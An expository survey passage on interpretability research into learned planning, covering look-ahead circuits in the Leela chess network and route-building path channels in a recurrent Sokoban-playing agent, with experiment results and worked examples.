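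For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. The third move's square had more than three times that effect, even though the comparison favoured the other squares by using the most damaging one each time.

The landing square of the opponent's reply showed no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or removing the opponent's best reply may leave the first move looking as good as before.

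### From the third move back to the first

Information on h4, the third move's landing square, is useful only if it reaches g6, the first move's landing square, where the network reads the first move's score. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, that head's largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

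Setting that single weight to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had less effect. The pathway fits the patching results, in which importance shifts from the third move's square to the first move's square after layer 12. But the drop from zeroing the single weight was smaller in most puzzles, so this head can't be the only route.

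Another set of heads seems to work out what the third move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves a knight can make, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move brings a rook to h4, the rook heads could determine what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers tested this on puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, which was made by a knight, bishop or rook. They stopped the heads for that kind of piece from carrying information out of the move's landing square, except back to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

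This result comes closest in the study to meeting the hardest of the three conditions for planning, evaluating a plan by predicting its consequences. Besides marking h4 as an important square, the network depends on information about what that particular piece could do from there, although the piece hasn't moved yet.

### Reading the third move with a probe

In the last experiment, Jenner and colleagues tested whether they could read the third move from the activations. They trained a probe that compares the activations for the first move's landing square with those for every other square and picks the third move's landing square. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from. They trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

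The probe's accuracy rose through the layers and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15 per cent. The random copy receives the same board, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. However, the puzzles make the task easier than it would be in an ordinary game, because each has a nearly forced line that Leela plays correctly. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information it finds, but the patching and attention results provide evidence that it does.

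### Fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. It sorted puzzles by the pattern of squares on which pieces land, because Leela seemed to process different patterns differently. The patterns for three successive moves (the player's, the opponent's, the player's) and the effects of patching the last square were as follows.

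| Where the three moves land | What typically happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player moves somewhere else | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The same order held when Cruz applied the patterns to moves 3, 4 and 5, and less clearly for moves 5, 6 and 7. Head 12 in layer 12 was again involved, carrying information straight from the fifth move's square to the first's in some puzzles and from the fifth to the third in others. In lines that didn't end in checkmate, a different head in the same layer carried more of this information. Some sets of puzzles didn't follow the pattern, and in some no single head had an effect.

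Cruz describes the network as processing information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence weakens quickly with distance. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better from Leela than from a network with random weights. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, at least for some patterns. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, although patching those squares had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

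Leela uses the same mechanism for moves 3 to 5 as for moves 1 to 3, which would be unnecessary if it had stored each five-move combination separately. But it doesn't seem to follow every kind of line with the same procedure, as a search program does whether the opponent captures or retreats. Its mechanism looks more like a set of reusable steps, each suited to certain kinds of tactic.

### Two lines at once

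Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with one best line, so their results could show look-ahead but not search, which requires comparing several lines. In a post about the paper, Jenner explains that a network could look ahead without searching by following a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, falling back on some safe move without examining where that led. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but says the evidence was anecdotal.

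Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and clearly predicts what follows each one. He also required the two lines to have different important squares and excluded lines ending in checkmate. Of more than four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

The two lines are labeled A and B here. When Cruz overwrote the landing square of B's first move, A's first move became more likely, but this is not very informative because the probabilities must add up to one. Overwriting the landing square of B's third move was more informative. It also often made A's first move more likely, and overwriting the landing square of A's third move often made B's first move more likely. So future moves from both lines affected the choice within the same forward pass, and the main head appeared to handle each line independently.

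These results are the best evidence so far that Leela considers more than one line of play, but the evidence is limited. The plots cover groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, the effects were smaller than in the one-line experiments, and the network clearly favoured one of the two moves in half or more of the puzzles. The results also don't show that Leela compares the outcomes of the two lines. Two separate mechanisms, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same results if the final layer chose the move with more support.

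### What the choice of puzzles does to the result

Jenner and colleagues designed their filters by looking at puzzles, not at the results of their experiments, so they didn't tune them to produce the effects they found. But the filters did favour puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. These make up 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original ones.

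The effects were much stronger in puzzles where the first two moves landed on the same square than in the remaining 17 per cent, where they landed on different squares. In that 17 per cent, the result for the main attention head reversed, and zeroing its other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the single weight from the third move's square to the first's. So the clearest account of how Leela uses information about future moves to choose its current move applies to sacrifices.

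Leela may not use look-ahead in most of its games. Jenner reports anecdotally that look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and notes that much of Leela's strength comes from choosing good moves in ordinary ones. The experiments show that look-ahead can arise in a network whose designers didn't build it in, but not how often Leela uses it.

### Look-ahead or a very good memory for tactics?

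A reader of Jenner's post on the forum LessWrong raised an objection that none of the experiments so far can answer. Chess players learn to recognise combinations of several moves at a glance, and a network might do the same. It might learn that a knight move to g6 often wins when the king is on h8, White covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it might learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook. To apply this pattern, the network has to check whether h4 is available, so overwriting the activations on h4 would ruin its answer even if it had never worked out what happens after the knight move.

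The commenter argues that the network must contain the information whether it looks ahead or recognises patterns, and that what matters is how it arrived at it. A system that looks ahead applies general skills, predicting a move and judging the result, to positions it has never seen. A system that recognises patterns fails if its training never included the relevant exception. It might have a general circuit for detecting that a bishop can reach h6 and still not use that fact to recognise that this particular sacrifice fails.

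Jenner replied that pattern recognition and look-ahead lie at opposite ends of a spectrum. A network that has learned that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4 might apply this only to h4, to the whole h-file, to any checkmate by a rook, to checkmates by bishops too, or even to a rook trapping a queen. Each step makes the mechanism more general, and he sees no obvious point where pattern recognition becomes look-ahead. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads as his main evidence that it uses shared mechanisms across a broad range of positions.

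The commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, with every example of one tactic removed from the checkmate training but kept in the move training. A network that looks ahead could still predict the checkmate by following its own moves to the end, while one that relies on recognition would have no basis for predicting it. Jenner expected a network to pass this test if the missing tactic was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one. He added that the result would depend on how much computation the two predictions shared, which makes the test harder to interpret.

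The disagreement continued in September 2024 with a LessWrong post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The post took up the paper's question of whether such networks learn look-ahead and search or are better understood as vast collections of heuristics and memorised data, and argued against learned search. A reply under the post, evidently from Jenner, rejected the idea of a turning point between heuristics and search. He argued that any step from a lookup table of answers towards a more general method immediately reduces the amount of stored knowledge. He had therefore avoided saying how much of Leela's play is pattern recognition, and argued only for a particular structure inside the network.

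That is a fair defence of the paper, whose claim is about look-ahead, not search. But it doesn't remove the objection, because the commenter's argument doesn't depend on a sharp boundary. It only requires a mechanism that is clearly pattern recognition and would give the same experimental results. The piece-movement heads make a table of memorised combinations unlikely, and the reuse across depths that Cruz found makes it even less likely. Neither result rules out a large stock of partly general patterns, and Cruz says he can't tell whether he observed planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

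There is less room for dispute about whether Leela's planning is general. Jenner expects any search inside Leela to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and thinks it probably couldn't be redirected to a different goal.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Leela sometimes misses a checkmate in three moves, which a program that searches every line three moves deep would never do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of puzzles in which the right move is Leela's first choice in an intermediate layer but not at the output.

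To see what Leela would play if it stopped early, researchers took the activations after a given layer, removed the contributions of all later layers, and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. Versions that stopped at different layers then played a tournament against one another and the full network.

| Network stops after | Elo rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
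| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength barely changes between layers 5 and 10 and then climbs steeply. In one puzzle the network solved, it favoured queen moves, then greedy captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. The network keeps changing its preferred move until the last few layers instead of settling gradually on one answer.

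Sandmann and colleagues then applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, but kept the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer and gets wrong at the output. In every one, the full network still gave a probability above 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves were on the board. About 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half ended in checkmate, about half of those in three moves. In these roughly 2,000 positions, following the correct line to its end would have shown that it wins.

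Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these unsolved puzzles and that something later overrides it. The third move's landing square still had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing a single weight in head 12 of layer 12 cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. A probe read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 63 per cent of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the override happens mainly in the last processing step.

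### A preference for safe play

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safety. In ordinary games, giving away a queen is nearly always a mistake, so a network does well to avoid it. To measure the preference, they used the scores that an older version of the chess engine Stockfish assigns to features such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated the average change in a score over all legal moves, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives each move m:

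Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m).

If a layer gives probability 0.7 to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a sacrifice that reduces it by 50, its preference is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attack the opponent's king or create threats. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and removing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network by calculating, from positions in ordinary games, which direction in the activations increases a given preference, and pushing the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the concern with the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the override. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the normal network fails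 and failed 129 that the normal network solves, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Pushing in random directions worked much less well.

The preference for safety therefore probably contributes to the override. The evidence that steering uncovers solutions the network has already calculated is weaker. On the general set, steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Going by the reported percentages, these make up nearly half of the 519 gains. Puzzle solutions are usually checks, captures and sacrifices, so steering towards aggressive play will find some of them whether or not the network has calculated them.

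The same doubt applies to the intermediate layers, which favour aggressive moves anyway and may reach some solutions that way. Sandmann and colleagues partly addressed it using forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the one weight that links the third move to the first cost the right move its top rank in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, so look-ahead contributed at least in those cases. In the others, look-ahead may have acted through a different route, or the network may have ranked the move first for cruder reasons.

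They also checked whether training had taught the network the wrong moves. Leela's policy learns to match how often the search program visits each move, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the right move received 93.1 per cent of the visits, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. These positions most likely never came up in training, and a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to rare positions where it fails. With enough search, the complete engine finds the right moves again.

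A network can thus represent a future line of play, depend on it in some positions and still act against it in others. In the forgotten puzzles, the plan does not determine the move, so one of the three conditions for planning is not met. Testing only Leela's moves would therefore underestimate what it works out internally, and someone who studied only its internals would overestimate how well it plays.

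### Unfamiliar boards in other chess networks

Cruz suggests testing Leela on versions of chess with slightly different rules. Other researchers have run similar tests, but on different networks, so we can't tell from their results whether Leela's look-ahead would still work under the changed rules.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluations and had it play without search. Jenner and colleagues consider it similar to Leela in architecture and strength, and say it may also look ahead internally. One version of Ruoss's network reached about 2054 Elo in normal blitz games but only about 1539 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a player with the lower rating would be expected to score about 5 per cent of the points against one with the higher rating. Ratings from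 different sets of opponents are only roughly comparable, but a drop of that size suggests that much of the network's skill depends on familiar positions.

Weak play in Chess960 doesn't show that the network fails to look ahead. The pieces move as usual, apart from a special rule for castling, so an ability to follow lines of play should carry over. But a player that looks ahead still has to judge the positions it reaches, and this network learned to judge them from ordinary chess. A planner that misjudged unfamiliar positions would also lose many games.

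For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (October 2025), Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270-million-weight network. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training games and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960 it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search. The legal moves in unfamiliar positions are good evidence that the network learned how the pieces move instead of memorising positions. But the taxi networks showed that a network can learn which moves are legal without using that information to compare routes. A more direct test of look-ahead would repeat the patching and probing experiments on Leela with Chess960 positions, to see whether the third move's square matters as much when the pieces start in unfamiliar places.

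## Planning inside networks that play Sokoban

Leela's look-ahead is clearest over three moves, in puzzles that researchers selected to study it, and they have traced only parts of the computation through its roughly 100 million weights. Researchers have studied planning in much more detail in a network with about 1.3 million weights that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This network represents pushes up to 50 moves before it makes them. Researchers have read these plans from its activations, edited them to change what the agent does, and worked out from the weights much of how the network builds them.

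### Mistakes that last

In Sokoban, an agent (@) has to push every box (B) onto a target (T). It walks one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but it can't pull.

```
# # # # # #
# . . . . #
# . B . T #
# @ . . . #
# # # # # #
```

Moving up, right, right solves this level. Moving right and then up makes it unsolvable, because the box ends up against the top wall and the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it back down. The agent can still walk around afterwards, and nothing on the board shows that the level is lost. In a maze, by contrast, a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps.

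A network could avoid this trap with a heuristic, such as never pushing a box against a wall that has no target along it. Such rules fail more often on harder levels, where the safety of a push can depend on where other boxes have to go later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that quickly solves every level of any size. It is also one of the domains in the PDDL tests where a classical planner still beat the best language model.

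### Three runs through three layers

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Their levels were ten-by-ten grids with walls around the edge and four boxes, and they trained on 900,000 of them. They also collected a medium set of levels that one trained network had failed ten times, and a hard set that a better network had failed ten times.

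Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps its working memory in the shape of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. To update a channel, the network computes each square's new number mainly from the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. It does this with a three-by-three table of weights, called a kernel, which is the same everywhere on the board. The version that did best in nearly all the tests has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before every move. The channels also carry over from one move to the next, so a computation can continue while the agent walks.

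Training was model-free, so nothing in it required the network to predict how a move would change the board. The agent gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every move.

The network with memory solved 99 per cent of new levels of ordinary difficulty after a billion training moves. A large network without memory solved 96 per cent, and an agent built with a learned simulator of the game solved 84 per cent.

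Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time. When the network was trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with a 33.5-point gap for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. With seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's score fell by only 3.5 points. Like the results on random grid maps, these rule out a lookup table but not a large set of local rules.

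### Time to think

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. The agent's success rate on medium levels rose by about 5 per cent. A network whose memory was a plain list of numbers, without the layout of the board, did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network for two billion moves and found that six waiting steps improved its performance by 4.7 per cent. Performance dropped slightly beyond sixteen steps.

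Extra time should help a planner, but it might also help a system that doesn't plan. The network's memory starts out empty, so it may need a few steps to build a full description of the board. Heuristics could also improve with repetition. If each tick marked a few more squares as dangerous for boxes, more ticks would give the network a better map of the dangers, even if it never represented a sequence of future moves.

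Taufeeque and colleagues found that in levels the network solved only with extra waiting steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them, which suggests that it was taking an easy point and blocking the rest of the level. The shortest solution also tended to be longer in levels that needed more waiting. But the amount of waiting a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. If the network searches, it probably doesn't search in the same order as A\*.

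The agent also gains thinking time by sometimes walking in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of them beginning within the first five moves. Making the agent wait six steps before its first move eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves matched those it had originally made after the loop in at least 60 per cent of levels.

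They then retrained the network with a waiting action that had a smaller penalty than walking. The total number of steps spent looping or waiting stayed about the same, but the agent spent more of them waiting. This is good evidence that most loops serve to gain computing time and aren't aimless wandering, though we can't tell from it what the network computes in that time.

### Reading the plan square by square

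Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design for 250 million moves and looked for plans in its activations. They guessed that a network with a board-shaped memory would store a plan as notes attached to squares, and they probed for two kinds of note:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again, and if so, from which side.
- **Box push direction:** whether a box will be pushed off this square again, and if so, which way.

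In the small level above, the agent enters the square to the left of the box from below, then enters the next two squares from the left. The box leaves its starting square and then the following square, moving right each time. For every other square, the answer to both questions is "never". These labels describe what the agent went on to do, so they are available only after it has finished the level.

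A probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for a single square and predicted up, down, left, right or never. With only 160 weights, it could do little to work out a route by itself. Bush and colleagues averaged its score over the five answers, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. They scored their control, a probe on the raw board, the same way.

Probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Letting a probe also see the surrounding squares helped a great deal on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations. The network had therefore already gathered the relevant information about a square's future and stored it at that square.

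When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets, and they changed from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box, and the network extended several at once. In one hand-made level, the early arrows led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have sealed the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target.

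These are chosen examples, but Bush and colleagues found similar behaviour on boards unlike any in training. When a wall appeared partway through a level and blocked the planned route, a new route formed. Arrows between boxes and targets appeared even on boards with no agent, although on some of these boards the plan later vanished, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

They also held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra ticks, and the arrows predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks passed. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plans also grew longer while the agent waited. Consistent with this, the agent tends to pace in loops when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does. At the start of a loop, their probe for box pushes scored 51 out of 100, compared with 68 at matching moments outside loops. The score then rose by 0.96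 points per step instead of 0.60.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited the arrows. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally took the short one. In some levels the agent walked the route, and in others it pushed a box along it. They made 25 levels of each type, then reflected and rotated them to get 200 of each.

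Each trained probe has a vector in activation space for each of its answers. The researchers added the "never" vector at squares on the short route, and the vector for moving along the long route at its start. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

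| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained directions worked surprisingly often, though their results varied widely between random probes. With only two routes available, a disturbance may succeed just by putting the agent off the short route. The trained directions worked much better for the agent's route in every layer, but only about 25 points better for the box's route in the first layer.

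The researchers wrote a direction onto only one square of the long route. In the examples they show, the network's arrows then covered the rest of that route. If the network only used each square's arrow to pick the next move, we would not expect it to fill in the others, so this is evidence that the network works out a route from a partial instruction.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 positions from the hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed what happened to it 49 per cent of the time. Changes that would have trapped the box often failed, and the figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers counted a position as a success if the change worked for any of the three other directions that avoided an obvious trap. Changing the agent's planned direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent by the more generous count. These rates are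 far below Bush and colleagues' near-perfect results for the agent's route because the agent's planned direction matters only while it isn't pushing a box, and the harder test included positions in which it was.

In most cases, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a worse plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed it. An agent that had stored only one route per level would have had no other route to follow.

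Bush and colleagues also followed these plans through training, saving a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans probes could read well also solved more levels after five waiting steps. In the 2024 network, most of the gain from waiting appeared within 70 million moves, under 4 per cent of its training. The gain grew a little until 200 million moves, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network got better at judging when to take its time. Many abilities improve together early in training, so the timing alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of the edits.

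### Channels that store future pushes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand and found that many correspond to a single direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that a box standing there will go right.

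Twenty channels represent the paths of boxes, ten represent the path of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Another eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and eight more extract the next move from the agent's path and pass it to the output.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the later push moves to the short-term channel.

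To test whether the plan is stored in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that a group of channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the success rate by 57.6 per cent. Erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore carry most of the long-term information, but the other channels also carry some that matters.

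The researchers also had more control over the network's plan when they edited the channels directly than when they used probes. Editing the box channels changed the planned action in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes, and editing the agent channels changed it in 53 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for probes. The researchers think the probes had picked up other channels that only correlated with the plan. Four more networks that they trained from different random starts also developed path channels, which makes it less likely that the arrangement is an accident of one training run.

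### How the network draws a route

A kernel determines how a number in one channel affects neighbouring squares, so Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan-building step from the weights. Two kernels connect a "box right" channel to itself. One spreads a high number to the square on the right, because a box that goes right lands there and can continue. The other spreads it to the square on the left, because a box that leaves a square going right may have come from there. Other kernels start a turn by passing the number to a channel for a different direction. The kernels for going straight have larger weights, so routes tend to turn only when necessary.

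Routes start at both boxes and targets, because the network's first layers produce high activations near them. Signals from walls and targets lower activations, which stops routes from running through those squares.

A simplified version is small enough to work by hand. Take a row of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. A finished plan has a 1 on squares 1 to 6 of the "right" channel. Suppose that at each tick every square takes the value

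new value = left neighbour + 2 × right neighbour,

limited to between −1 and 1. The box adds 1 to its own square, and the target adds 1 to the square just before it. The target's own square and the square behind the box stay at 0. The weights 1 and 2 are invented for the example.

| Tick | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
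| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet after two ticks. Growing from the box alone would have taken five.

In a second version of the level, square 4 is a wall and the path to the target leads down from the box. The corridor to the right is now a dead end. A positive value that reaches the wall turns into −1 and stays there.

| Tick | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 (wall) |
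|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At tick 4, for example, square 3 receives 1 from the left and 2 × −1 from the right, for a total of −1. The same weights that grew the route have now erased it all the way back to the box. While the "right" channel was strong on the box's square, it suppressed the "down" channel there. Now that "right" is negative there, "down" can grow and connect to the target.

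The real network has 96 channels and more than a million weights, and each of its layers can add a square to a route, so it can extend a route by several squares before each move. But the researchers saw the same sequence of events in it. On a 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall, negative values spread along the route, and a different route then formed and connected to the box. When the researchers forced the values at that wall to be positive, the network's route went straight through the wall.

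They repeated this edit at moments in 512 levels when part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive stopped the fading in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 49 per cent for short-term ones. The lower figure is not surprising, since negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as determining which of two directions a box will take.

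### Choosing between two routes

Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, and only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a box that could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, but one was slightly stronger and eliminated the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. These suppressing connections had formed by about 19 million training moves, less than 1 per cent of the total.

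Studies have reached different conclusions about whether this is search, in the sense of generating and comparing several lines of play. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned each plan a value. Bush and colleagues examined the arrows and described a parallel search from both ends. The later work on the channels supports Bush and colleagues on whether the network holds several plans at once, because two complete routes can coexist before the network settles on one.

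However, the network compares routes by a cruder measure than expected reward. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and set the starting activations so that each route lacked only its last two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. Training penalised the agent for every step, but short routes normally connect sooner, so this preference works well as a substitute for counting steps.

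The network is therefore a planner with a heuristic inside it. Evaluation was the only one of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for which they had just qualitative evidence. The spread of negative values from an obstacle provides a mechanism for evaluation. The network represents a push, detects that it is impossible, and drops the pushes that led up to it, all before the agent moves. But this process mainly checks whether a route is possible, and much less whether it is good.

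Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They regard the numbers in the path channels as a learned measure of value, because targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. The label fits if connecting boxes to targets counts as a goal, but it would be misleading if it suggested a goal that the network could pursue by other means. The "value" exists only as numbers assigned to squares, which encode the direction to push a box.

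### Bigger boards

Kernels work on boards of any size, but the last part of the network, which turns the channels into a move, accepts only boards of ten by ten. To test larger levels, the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with small probes that read the next move from the channels. The probes agreed with the original output on 78 per cent of moves in medium levels, so they were a rough substitute. On a collection of levels by other designers, the modified network solved:

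| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten squares in both directions | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than ten in one direction | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than ten in both | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Larger levels are usually harder, so the fall in performance doesn't measure the effect of size alone. The successes are more informative because some of the levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes of any training level.

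A zig-zag corridor tests route length separately from difficulty, because it offers no choices. The network solved every zig-zag up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however much time it had. If the network had only needed to keep extending its route, more time should have helped.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced these failures to the channels, where the numbers along a route shrink a little with every square. On a long route, they fade to nothing before the two ends meet. Training had made the kernels just strong enough for small boards. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the channels by 1.2, without any retraining. The network then solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end, which it had previously failed from 30 by 30. Still larger levels failed for the same reason as before. With a factor of 1.4, the plan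 on the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, and the numbers elsewhere on the board became chaotic. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved this level, but its detailed account reports that 1.2 solved it and 1.4 failed.

The network had already learned a step-by-step procedure for finding routes, but the procedure was too weak to succeed at 16 squares. The failure alone could also have meant that the network had memorised routes up to a certain length. But scaling a few sets of weights by a single number repaired it, and that would not teach the network routes it had never stored. No single factor worked for every size, however, so the network hasn't learned a procedure that works on a board of any size, as a short computer program for finding routes would.

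### Beyond the grid

Guez and colleagues trained networks of the same design on other tasks, including finding a way through obstacles, collecting keys to open coloured boxes, a simplified Pac-Man and five Atari games, and the networks did well. Each network learned its own weights from scratch, so the results show that the design suits many problems but don't show that any one network can plan in more than one. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary signs of plans in a Pac-Man network, and write that it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

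The Sokoban network's planning may not carry over to other rules, because its "box right" kernels encode the fact that a push to the right moves a box exactly one square. If a pushed box instead slid until it hit something, the network would still plan to turn boxes halfway along open corridors, where they could no longer stop. The network would have to learn new kernels, while a classical planner would need only a new description of the action.

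The network's method is even harder to extend to problems without a board, such as Blocksworld, which has no neighbouring squares for a kernel to connect. In principle, we could represent each state of a small problem as a point, link it to the states one action away, and let numbers spread from the start and the goal in much the same way, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Even in Sokoban, four boxes can occupy 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and the network doesn't keep a number for each arrangement. It plans a path for each box over the same 64 squares, which works because most of a box's path doesn't depend on where the other boxes are. This wouldn't work for a problem in which every part depends on every other part.

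Both research groups also report similar plans in a Sokoban network without memory, which processes its input in a single pass through many layers. But that network also uses small kernels on a grid, and the researchers note that a transformer might learn something quite different.

### What remains unexplained

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label. The researchers describe them as not very useful, but they are among the 37 channels whose memory the network needed to reach its full success rate.

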